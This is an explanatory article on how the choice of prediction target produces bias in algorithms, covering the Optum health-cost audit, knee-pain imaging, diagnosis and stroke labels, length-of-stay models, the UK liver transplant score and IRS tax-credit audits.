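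Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poor patients may still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that race may also matter directly, through discrimination or distrust of doctors. The researchers cite a trial in Oakland in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The audit could not determine how much each cause contributed.

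### What the 46.5% figure means

News reports of the study often led with the finding that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation. The researchers looked for a White patient above the 97th percentile who had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient below it, and swapped the two. They repeated this until the next White patient to lose a place had as many chronic conditions as the next Black patient to gain one.

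The top 3% of the sample is about 3,000 patient-years, so the swaps would increase the number of places for Black patients from about 530 to about 1,400.

Nature overstated the result when it reported that the share "would be 46.5% if the algorithm were unbiased". The simulation compares the conditions patients turned out to have, which no forecast could know exactly in advance. It also brings in only Black patients from below the line, although some White patients below it must also have been sicker than people above it. A rule that took the sickest patients of either race would have given some of those places to White patients. The simulation shows well how much higher the bar was for Black patients, but it is a poor guide to what a better algorithm would do. The researchers had to build alternative algorithms to find that out.

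### Three targets compared

Cost was an understandable choice of target. The programme was partly meant to save money, and patients with high future costs might offer the largest savings. The rest of the industry made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Cost is also easy to use. Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that it sums up many health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

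To test how the choice of target affected the results, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three algorithms in the same way, without race as an input, on a random two thirds of their data. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers then applied each algorithm to the remaining third and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

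| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Compared with the patients chosen by the total-cost algorithm, those chosen by the conditions algorithm account for about a quarter less of total costs and about 40% more of the chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues are therefore a little generous in describing the algorithms' accuracy as notably similar, on the grounds that no column on costs or conditions varies by more than 4.4 percentage points. Each algorithm is best at predicting its own target, so an organisation that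 cares only about total costs would lose some accuracy by switching.

But total costs are probably the wrong measure even for a hospital that wants to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The column on avoidable costs is therefore the most relevant to savings. On that measure, the algorithm trained on chronic conditions does almost as well as the one trained on total costs (18.2% against 18.7%). The algorithm trained on avoidable costs does better than both, and its top group has 1.5 times as many Black patients as the total-cost group. This hospital, at least, could have chosen a fairer target without giving up savings.

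Black patients also made up only 14.1% of those the total-cost algorithm selected, compared with 17.7% for the commercial product. The manufacturer had trained its product on national data, whereas the researchers trained theirs on data from this hospital. The samples differ slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the theory that fitting a prediction more closely to a biased label can worsen inequality.

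A table like this shows that the choice of target matters, but not which target is right. If a hospital switched targets and the racial makeup of its top group changed a lot, it would know that at least one of the two targets treated the groups differently from how the ideal target would. The reasons for choosing chronic conditions over total costs have to come from the programme's purpose and from the blood tests, which agree with the conditions and not with the costs.

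### What the doctors changed

The score did not enrol anyone by itself. Doctors could consider everyone above the 55th percentile, and they knew things about their patients that were not in the insurance claims. Obermeyer and colleagues checked how much this helped by comparing actual enrolment (1.3% of the sample) with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the places were filled | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
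|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The second row shows what would happen if the hospital kept its actual enrolment rate at each score level but chose patients at random. Actual enrolment improved on random selection by less than one percentage point, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias, though the evidence may be too weak to support even that.

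If the hospital had kept the same enrolment rate at each score but picked the patients with the worst predicted health, 26.9% of the places would have gone to Black patients, and the enrolled group would have had nearly twice as many chronic conditions in total. The patients who did enrol accounted for no more of the hospital's chronic illness than randomly chosen patients would have.

The doctors were not responsible for all of this, because enrolment also depended on where a patient's doctor practised, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether the patient had stayed insured. Some patients may also have declined. The simulations leave out these obstacles, so their figures are probably better than a real programme could achieve.

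The study also has no record of what doctors would have done without a score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should always compare an algorithm with human decisions before concluding that it makes things worse. In his team's unpublished comparisons in public health, criminal justice and education, the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. Obermeyer and colleagues show that a different target would have done better than the combination of this algorithm and these doctors, but not that patients would have been better off with doctors alone.

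### Is a count of conditions a fair test?

The audit depends on how well its measures of health capture need. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that have been diagnosed, so if Black patients get less care, doctors will miss more of their illnesses, and the true gap in health will be wider than the study found. The study could also overstate the gap, because Black patients in the sample spent more days in hospital, where staff may record more diagnoses. A simple count also gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure.

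The laboratory results are the best evidence against this objection, since a patient's blood sugar doesn't depend on whether anybody wrote down "diabetes". The difference in average results would still exaggerate the difference in health if Black patients were tested only when they were already unwell. But uneven testing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it would have to skew five separate measurements in this way, including blood pressure, which clinics check at most visits.

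Obermeyer and colleagues also considered whether the programme itself could have distorted the comparison. If care management quickly made people healthier, the patients with the highest scores would look less sick than they would have without it, and the score would seem worse than it was. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

A more basic objection is that a hospital with a limited number of nurses wants to find the patients who would benefit most from their help, and these are not always the sickest. Someone with six chronic conditions may be too ill for a nurse's telephone calls to make much difference, while someone with two may end up in the emergency department after missing one prescription. Obermeyer and colleagues write that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which turns a difficult question about cause and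 effect into an easier one about prediction. Their audit makes the same assumption. It shows that the algorithm failed to find the neediest patients fairly, but only an experiment could show whether the programme would have helped those patients most.

### Retraining with the manufacturer

All of this evidence came from one hospital, whose patients and billing habits might have been unusual. That concern largely went away when the manufacturer, after hearing from the researchers, repeated their analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, the Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the White patients.

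The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target from future costs to an index that combined predictions of health and costs. They kept everything else the same, including the training process and the exclusion of race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, puts the reduction at 86%, but the study's two counts give 84%.

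This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the problem, because nothing else changed, but weaker evidence that the new version would serve patients well. The researchers judged the new version by chronic conditions, and its target was partly a prediction of health, so a large improvement on that measure was to be expected. A total across millions of people also doesn't show how many of them would have gained or lost a place.

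Obermeyer and colleagues kept working with the manufacturer without pay, hoping it would include the changes in a future version of the product. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning the software with another variable was easy, but deciding which variable to use was hard.

The study's data, as well as its findings, contributed to its influence on later research. The patients' records were confidential, so the researchers published an artificial dataset with similar statistical properties, along with their code. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* also came out of the work. Researchers have since tested newer methods for checking a target, such as the one in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), on the same three targets.

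### The manufacturer's defence

The study did not name the product. Within days, reporters and regulators identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the health insurance and services company UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, the heads of New York's health and financial services departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

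UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, and it is half of what the study found. The dispute is over what buyers thought they were getting. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs. If Optum had sold the score plainly as a forecast of medical costs, hospitals would have had more reason to ask whether costs were what they wanted to predict.

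Optum also called the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading", in a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. It said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information that should guide enrolment, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. That is a reasonable description of how hospitals ought to use the product, but this hospital did involve its doctors, and the people it enrolled were hardly different from those a lottery among patients with similar scores would have picked. The hospital does bear part of the responsibility, because it had made enrolment automatic for patients with the top 3% of scores.

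Scientific American asked eight of the top American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all declined to comment.

In 2020, one competitor, the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, published a test of two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients. It used the study's definition, under which a model is biased if Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same score, and reported no sign of bias. This may show that such models can avoid the problem, but Milliman had an interest in finding that its own products were unbiased.

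### Whether cost targets are still in use

Obermeyer and colleagues had hoped that other manufacturers would follow the example of an industry leader. A year after the study, Ross (2020) found little sign of that in *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care*, an investigation for the health news site STAT. Ross reported that at least half a dozen other widely used products predicted costs in much the same way. None of the developers of the most widely used systems warned customers about racial disparities, and they stressed in their product descriptions that the software could direct help to the neediest patients. In one case, an algorithm gave a White patient a score four times as high as that of a Black patient with very similar health problems, though a single pair of patients is weak evidence about the average gap.

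In December 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth, to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). California's attorney general later began a statewide inquiry into racial bias in health care algorithms.

More than four years later, Obermeyer testified at a Senate hearing that Wyden held on AI in health care. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) credited the senators' letters with "a great impact" but said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He added that poorer, rural and less educated patients also get less care than they need, so an algorithm that predicts costs will underestimate their health needs too.

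His main proposal to the senators was that public insurance programmes should refuse to pay for products that label cost predictions as measures of "health risks" or "health needs", as many developers were still doing. Buyers would need a clear statement of what an algorithm predicts and a test, on independent data, of whether it does so accurately for each group, but they would not have to inspect its inner workings. Under that rule, the strength of UnitedHealth's defence of Impact Pro would have depended heavily on how the product was labelled.

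At the same hearing, Wyden blamed the original failure on a lack of oversight, saying that "there was nobody watching" (*Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*, 2024). He said the federal health department still did not oversee how insurers and health systems used such tools.

Researchers were still building cost models in 2024, when *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* developed models for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers checked the cost forecasts for bias by comparing predicted with actual monthly costs in each racial and ethnic group. Impact Pro would have passed that check. The researchers also tested how well their models identified the patients in each group who would need urgent care, and whether removing race from the inputs made the results worse. But they judged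 that need from records of visits, which, like costs, reflect the care people received.

It is uncertain how many health systems still chose patients by predicted cost in 2025 and 2026. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey across 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, for purposes that included detecting fraud and deciding in advance whether to approve treatment. That figure doesn't show which outcomes the insurers' software predicts. A hospital may still have to ask its vendor what its own software predicts.

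## Reanalyses of other medical targets: pain, diagnosis, length of stay and survival

Obermeyer and colleagues could check predicted costs against blood tests because the hospital had both. Cost is an obviously indirect measure of illness, but many medical algorithms predict things that seem much closer to health, such as a radiologist's grade, a doctor's diagnosis, the length of a hospital stay or survival after an operation. Predicting these can still favour some patients over others who need help just as much. Researchers already had a better measure for knee pain, but collecting one for liver transplants takes decades.

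### Knee pain

Osteoarthritis is a gradual breakdown of the joints. Radiologists grade its severity in the knee from X-rays, often on a scale published in 1957, and the grade influences who gets a knee replacement. Black, lower-income and less educated patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade might miss damage that hurts. An algorithm trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not show which explanation is right, because it would also miss any damage the grades miss.

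Stanford HAI's *Better Measuring Stick* describes how a team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley trained a neural network to predict patients' own reports of pain instead. The data came from a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the team trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295. The network's only input was the knee X-ray, and its main target was the patient's score for that knee on a standard pain questionnaire.

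The researchers then measured how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could explain. In simplified form, their calculation was

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

where group is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so b is the difference in pain between Black patients and others whose knees are equally bad. If a severity measure captures the causes of the extra pain, b shrinks when that measure enters the formula. The radiologists' grade explained 9% of the racial gap, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 16%. The network's predictions explained 43%, or 4.7 times as much. The results for income and education were similar, though they are not independent confirmation, since 63% of the Black patients had lower incomes, against 34% of the others.

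Stress does not show up on an X-ray, so the result suggests that much of the extra pain comes from the knee itself. But a network that had learned to recognise a patient's race from the image would also shrink the gap, so this holds only if the predictions also track pain within each racial group. More than half of the racial gap remained, and stress or damage that X-rays don't show could explain it.

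The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well as the target. Networks trained without Black, lower-income or less educated patients did worse than networks trained on mixed samples of the same size.

The better target was already available because the study had collected pain questionnaires along with the X-rays. To use this target, a hospital would have to ask its patients to fill in a similar questionnaire. The old grade disadvantaged patients whose pain it failed to explain, and they may have missed out on surgery as a result. It is unknown whether more of them would get surgery with the new measure, because the researchers tested its predictions but not its effect on treatment.

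### Diagnosed and undiagnosed disease

Diagnoses are a popular prediction target because hospital records contain so many of them, but those records omit diseases that no doctor has found. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey shows how much diabetes goes undiagnosed, because its staff ask participants whether a doctor has ever told them they have the disease and also test their blood.

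*Designing equitable algorithms* uses the survey to train a model to predict doctors' diagnoses from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. It then checks the scores against a fuller label that counts anyone with a positive blood test or a diagnosis, since a blood test alone would miss people whose treatment keeps their blood sugar normal. The scores are miscalibrated on this fuller label even though the model had each person's race or ethnicity, because it used that information to predict who would be diagnosed rather than who was ill.

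If doctors never diagnose diabetes in someone who doesn't have it, the chance of a diagnosis is

P(diagnosed) = P(diabetes) × P(diagnosed | diabetes)

Suppose two people each have a 20% chance of having diabetes. One has health insurance, and doctors have diagnosed 80% of the diabetes cases among people like her. The other has no insurance, and doctors have diagnosed only 50% of the cases among people like him. A model trained on diagnoses, with insurance as an input, will give her a score of 16% and him a score of 10%. A clinic that uses these scores to decide whom to call in for a blood test will call her first, even though he is more likely to have undiagnosed diabetes (10%, compared with 4% for her).

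*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) reports the first part of this pattern in the same survey. Two ordinary regression models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and adding insurance status was likely to make decisions under-serve uninsured people even more. A third model treated a diagnosis as depending on both the disease and access to health care, and corrected for the effect of access. Although it was trained only on diagnoses, it was well calibrated on actual diabetes and predicted it better than either regression.

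Guerdan and colleagues recommend this approach. The correction works only if the assumptions about access are right, and nobody could have checked those assumptions without the blood tests.

Here too the better measure already existed, in a survey that anyone can download. But a national survey can't supply the blood tests missing for a clinic's own patients, so the clinic would have to pay to test at least a sample of people, including some who rarely come in. The problem is probably worse in poorer countries. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that health records there often omit diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, or include them only once they are advanced.

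A better label is much harder to get for strokes. In a 2017 paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which emergency patients would soon receive a diagnosis of stroke. Some of the strongest predictors made medical sense, such as an earlier stroke or a history of heart disease. Others, including accidental injuries, screening for colon cancer and sinusitis, did not. These all appear in the files of people who go to the doctor when something is wrong, or who turn up for recommended tests. A stroke enters the records only if the patient seeks help and a doctor recognises it, so a recorded stroke partly measures who seeks and receives care.

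This label disadvantages people whose strokes doctors miss. *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data* lists Black and Hispanic people, women, older people on Medicare and people in rural areas as less likely to get a diagnosis in time for treatment. It proposes a prediction model as part of the remedy, especially for rural emergency departments with few diagnostic tools. The model could help if its training data included strokes that doctors recognised late. The data would still omit strokes that nobody recognised, and to find those, a hospital would have to scan people it had sent home and people who never came.

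Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, want ethics committees and journal editors to ask what a label records before a study goes ahead, because it "may record undertesting rather than disease" even when the dataset is secure and the model is reproducible.

### Length of stay

A model that predicts length of stay can direct help unfairly even though hospitals know exactly how long each patient stayed. Rajkomar and colleagues reported an example in 2018 from the University of Chicago's hospital, which wanted to predict which patients would go home soon so that case managers could help with the arrangements and free beds earlier. Adding patients' zip codes made the forecasts more accurate. But people from richer, mostly White areas tended to have shorter stays, so the model would have sent case managers to them and away from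 patients in poorer areas who had more obstacles to going home. The hospital's analysts caught the problem before the model went into use, when they saw which neighbourhoods would benefit.

The hospital wanted to know which patients' stays a case manager could shorten, but no column in its data recorded that. A closer measure would have been the number of days each patient stayed after being well enough to leave, since help with transport or home care might save those days. Doctors would have to note when each patient was ready to leave, which takes little time but wouldn't provide data on past cases.

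Checks of this kind of model can easily miss what the Chicago analysts noticed. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model at the University of California, Davis, that helps choose patients for care management by predicting emergency visits and hospital stays over the next 12 months. The researchers compared predicted with actual visits by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood deprivation. This comparison would show whether the model underestimates a group's visits, but it would miss any group whose members need hospital care and don't go.

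### Survival after a liver transplant

The UK's scheme for allocating livers tries to measure benefit directly. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered most livers from donors who died of brain injury to named adults on a single national list. When the donor's heart stopped first, doctors at a nearby transplant centre choose the recipient. Previously, each region's livers went to its own centre, which chose patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*).

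The British Liver Trust describes three goals the designers could have chosen. Ranking by need puts the sickest first, ranking by utility favours those who would live longest with the new liver, and ranking by benefit favours those who would gain the most life from it. The designers chose benefit. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a simulation had shown that this choice would reduce deaths on the waiting list and maximise years of life across the whole patient population.

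Let T₁ be the number of years a patient will live with the transplant and T₀ the number without it. The ideal target is the average gain, E[T₁] − E[T₀]. The algorithm estimates something slightly different:

score = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)]

Here min(T, 5) is the smaller of T and 5, so survival beyond five years isn't counted. A 30-year-old who would live another 35 years with a new liver is credited with five years, the same as a 65-year-old who would live another six. If the 30-year-old is also likely to survive longer than the 65-year-old without a transplant, she gets the lower score, even though she stands to gain far more years of life.

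Researchers applied the score to patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit and found a twofold difference by age. The table gives the median in each group. UKELD is the older British measure of the severity of liver disease.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, out of five years | 861 days | 263 days |
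| Predicted survival with a transplant, out of five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough to probably get an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the list, whereas many younger patients had to be gravely ill to reach such a score.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace this to the five-year limit. The developers chose that limit because data for the period "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would understate how much younger people would gain.

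The third row of the table shows another problem. Almost everyone does well for five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with the new liver hardly varies and has little effect on the ranking. Nearly all of the gap of about 600 days between the two age groups' scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm mostly measures need, the goal its designers had decided against. Replacing five-year benefit with five-year need would therefore change very little, since changing a target's name or formula doesn't help if the new one ranks people in the same order.

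There is still a case for the ranking, since older patients may well die sooner while they wait than younger patients with equally diseased livers. After the scheme began, death rates became more equal across the age range, and deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 6% to 12% since. The scheme also made allocation national, so even the early improvement may not be due to the score.

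Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that this sort of claim was wrong and could worry patients unduly. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because the score ranked them as the patient who would benefit most, and another 285 had received one by other routes. These figures refute the claim that young adults can't get priority, but showing whether it is harder for them to get a liver than for older patients would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, in which younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

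Measuring survival over a longer period would help younger patients, but perhaps by less than their advocates expect. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients with and without transplants over a much longer period than five years. The average gain was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years from 70 onwards. On these figures, the older group's twofold advantage disappears, but people in their thirties and forties gain hardly more than people in their fifties and sixties. These averages also exclude years beyond a cut-off, which still leaves out more years for the young than for the old. The patients who received transplants may also have differed from those who did not in ways that affected survival.

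Unlike the pain questionnaires, the better measure did not exist when the developers needed it, because it required 20 years of follow-up, which no amount of funding could have sped up. They could have extended the survival curves using stated assumptions about life after year five. The results would have been less certain than the five-year data, but the cap also rests on an assumption, that those later years are worth nothing. More data had accumulated by April 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, asked for more weight on the years beyond the cap and for the score to include quality of life. One patient who had waited more than three years described being too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa.

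Survival data would miss that kind of need, however long the follow-up. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in early adulthood, and its members report especially long waits. The committee reviewing the scheme agreed that the risk of death alone does not capture need, but there is no validated tool for measuring quality of life in this setting.

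According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 reply to the committee's draft report, the committee recommended a simpler score based on need that includes quality-of-life measures and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It also recommended setting up an appeals process immediately and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. The change to age addresses an input, but if the new score still predicts short-term survival, other inputs that vary with age could bring back part of the gap.

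At the turn of 2026, Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the committee had finished its review and that the work would move to implementation, led by Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the Edinburgh study. The change may take a while. PSC Support noted that some adjustments to the existing scheme went unimplemented for more than five years after the experts agreed on them.

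## Audits of benefit and tax checks: errors standing in for fraud or lost revenue

Unlike a patient waiting for a liver, a person filing a tax return or benefit claim does not want a high score, because it means that somebody will check the return or claim and may hold back money in the meantime. The agency wants to find fraud or recover lost revenue, but its files record something broader: an auditor corrected a tax return, a caseworker refused a payment, or a review found a claim incorrect. An honest mistake on a form can lead to any of these.

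### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers for their race, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The study used about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year, of which the IRS had audited roughly 780,000.

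They began by estimating each taxpayer's chance of being Black from a first name F, a surname S and a small neighbourhood G, typically of 600 to 3,000 people. The method assumes that these three facts are unrelated among people of the same race, so it can multiply their probabilities:

P(Black | F, S, G) = P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black) / K

K is the sum of the top line and the same product for people who are not Black. The assumption is probably false, since names and neighbourhoods are correlated in other ways, but a version based on neighbourhood alone gave similar results.

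Elzayn and colleagues then turned these probabilities into a gap in audit rates, D, in two ways. The weighted estimate counts someone with a 70% chance of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The straight-line estimate fits a line to audit rates as the probability rises, and takes the difference between its two ends. With Y for being audited, B for actual race and b for the estimated probability, the two estimates in a large sample are

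weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black face more audits. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, audits become more common as that probability rises, perhaps because people with distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods tend to have lower incomes. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the weighted estimate, which is too low, and the straight-line estimate, which is too high.

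To check the signs of the two covariances, the researchers matched taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters state their race. Both were positive, so the national gap is between the weighted and straight-line estimates. The weighted estimate is 0.81 percentage points, with audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The straight-line estimate is 1.34 points, with rates of 1.71% and 0.36%. Among the matched North Carolina taxpayers, the gap by stated race was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the whole country.

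### The Earned Income Tax Credit

Most of the gap is among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The credit goes to workers on low and middle incomes, and its amount depends on their earnings and number of children. It is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. The IRS audited 1.45% of claimants and 0.31% of other taxpayers.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but in the main breakdown that explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates. Around 70% comes from unequal audit rates among claimants, though other breakdowns put this share between 32% and 83%. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. The difference was largest among unmarried men with dependents, at more than four percentage points.

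Deliberate discrimination by auditors is an unlikely cause, because an automated program that did not use race as an input picked about three quarters of the audited EITC returns. The IRS conducted 94% of these audits by letter and started about two thirds of them before paying the refund. A claimant who didn't reply in time would generally lose the disputed credit.

Black claimants tended to underreport more tax than others, whether by mistake or on purpose. But Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others at every level of underreporting. That fails the test of equity for a burden. Ordinary audits measure underreporting only among taxpayers the IRS chose to audit (the selective labels problem), so the researchers also used 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014, in which the IRS checked a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line.

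### What an audit rule looks for

The random audits also let researchers simulate other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. One rule ranked returns by the predicted dollars of wrongly claimed refundable credits, counting the EITC and two others. A second ranked them by predicted underreported tax from any source. The researchers also ranked returns by the true amounts, to show what a perfect forecast would do. Every rule in the table audits 1.45% of claimants.

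| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underreported tax found per year | Examiner cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $33 |
| True wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $55 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $344 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $250 |

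The last column is based on the study's average costs of about $370 for a return with substantial business income and $23 for any other return. The amounts found are what auditors would propose to add, before subtracting anything overturned on appeal or never paid.

The first row is close to the IRS's actual audit rates, which were about 3.0% for Black claimants and 1.0% for others. Government documents also describe the main EITC audit program as a search for people who don't qualify for refundable credits. With total underreporting as the target, the racial gap reverses and the audits find almost twice as much underreported tax, but each audit costs about ten times as much.

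The gap reverses because the two targets flag returns with different mistakes. Refundable credits depend heavily on children, and 80% of the returns with the largest true credit errors wrongly claimed a dependent. That mistake appeared on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Family structure probably explains part of this difference, since an unmarried person can't claim a partner's child under the rules, even if he helps support the child.

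The largest errors in total tax come mostly from self-employed people who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit. A wrongly claimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit, but there is no such limit on hidden income. Most of these people are not Black, and a rule based only on credits gives them low priority because the credit is a small part of what they owe.

If the ideal target is lost revenue, wrongly claimed credits are a poor proxy. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, a blog post on the study, argues that a dollar lost through hidden income is the same as a dollar lost through a mistaken credit. But even with a better target, prediction can widen the racial gap in audit rates. If claimants were ranked by true underreporting, non-Black claimants would be audited at 2.2 times the rate of Black claimants. Ranking them by predicted underreporting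 raises that to 3.8 times.

The IRS could instead look for returns that are likely to contain an error of any size. Elzayn and colleagues simulated this by predicting whether an audit would find an error of at least $100. This rule audited relatively more Black claimants than the dollar-based rule when it predicted total underreporting, but relatively fewer when it predicted wrongly claimed credits, which narrowed the gap.

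Audit rules that predict whether a return contains an error tend to bring in less money than rules that predict the size of the error. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches across the income range and found that predicting the amount increased revenue and moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes. Audits chosen by looking for any error are probably cheaper, because the IRS usually audits people on lower incomes by mail, but the EITC study estimated costs only for the rules based on dollars.

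Elzayn and colleagues changed their explanation of the racial gap between drafts. In the January 2023 working paper, they named three policies that raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers: trying to minimise audits that find nothing, targeting refundable credits, and limiting the number of complicated returns audited. In the published version, they give most weight to the targeting of credits. They conclude that searching for any error can't explain the actual gap, because that rule reduces the gap among credit audits. Limiting audits of complicated returns raises the Black share of audits under the total-tax rule, but not to the actual level.

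The published version also finds that prediction errors widen the racial gap. Auditing the claimants with the largest true credit errors would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, but using a simulated forecast of those errors produced a gap of 1.75 points, and the gap in real audits was about 1.95. So even if credit errors were the right target, Black claimants would still be audited too often. One possible reason is that the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's details were missing for 54% of the children on Black claimants' returns and 37% of those on others', which makes it harder for the IRS to recognise a Black father as eligible.

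When the researchers removed six important inputs that differed greatly by race, the credit forecast performed about as well as before and the racial gap became much smaller. IRS secrecy rules prevented them from publishing whether the same change would work in the real system.

### What the IRS changed

In September 2023, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency would substantially cut the number of letter audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits, and would test changes to how it selected returns. It also planned to study whether it could check business income by letter, which would remove much of the extra cost in the table. The following year, the Government Accountability Office reported in *Tax Enforcement* that the IRS's process for planning audits still didn't adequately address equity, and that the agency's oversight of automated selection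 had gaps.

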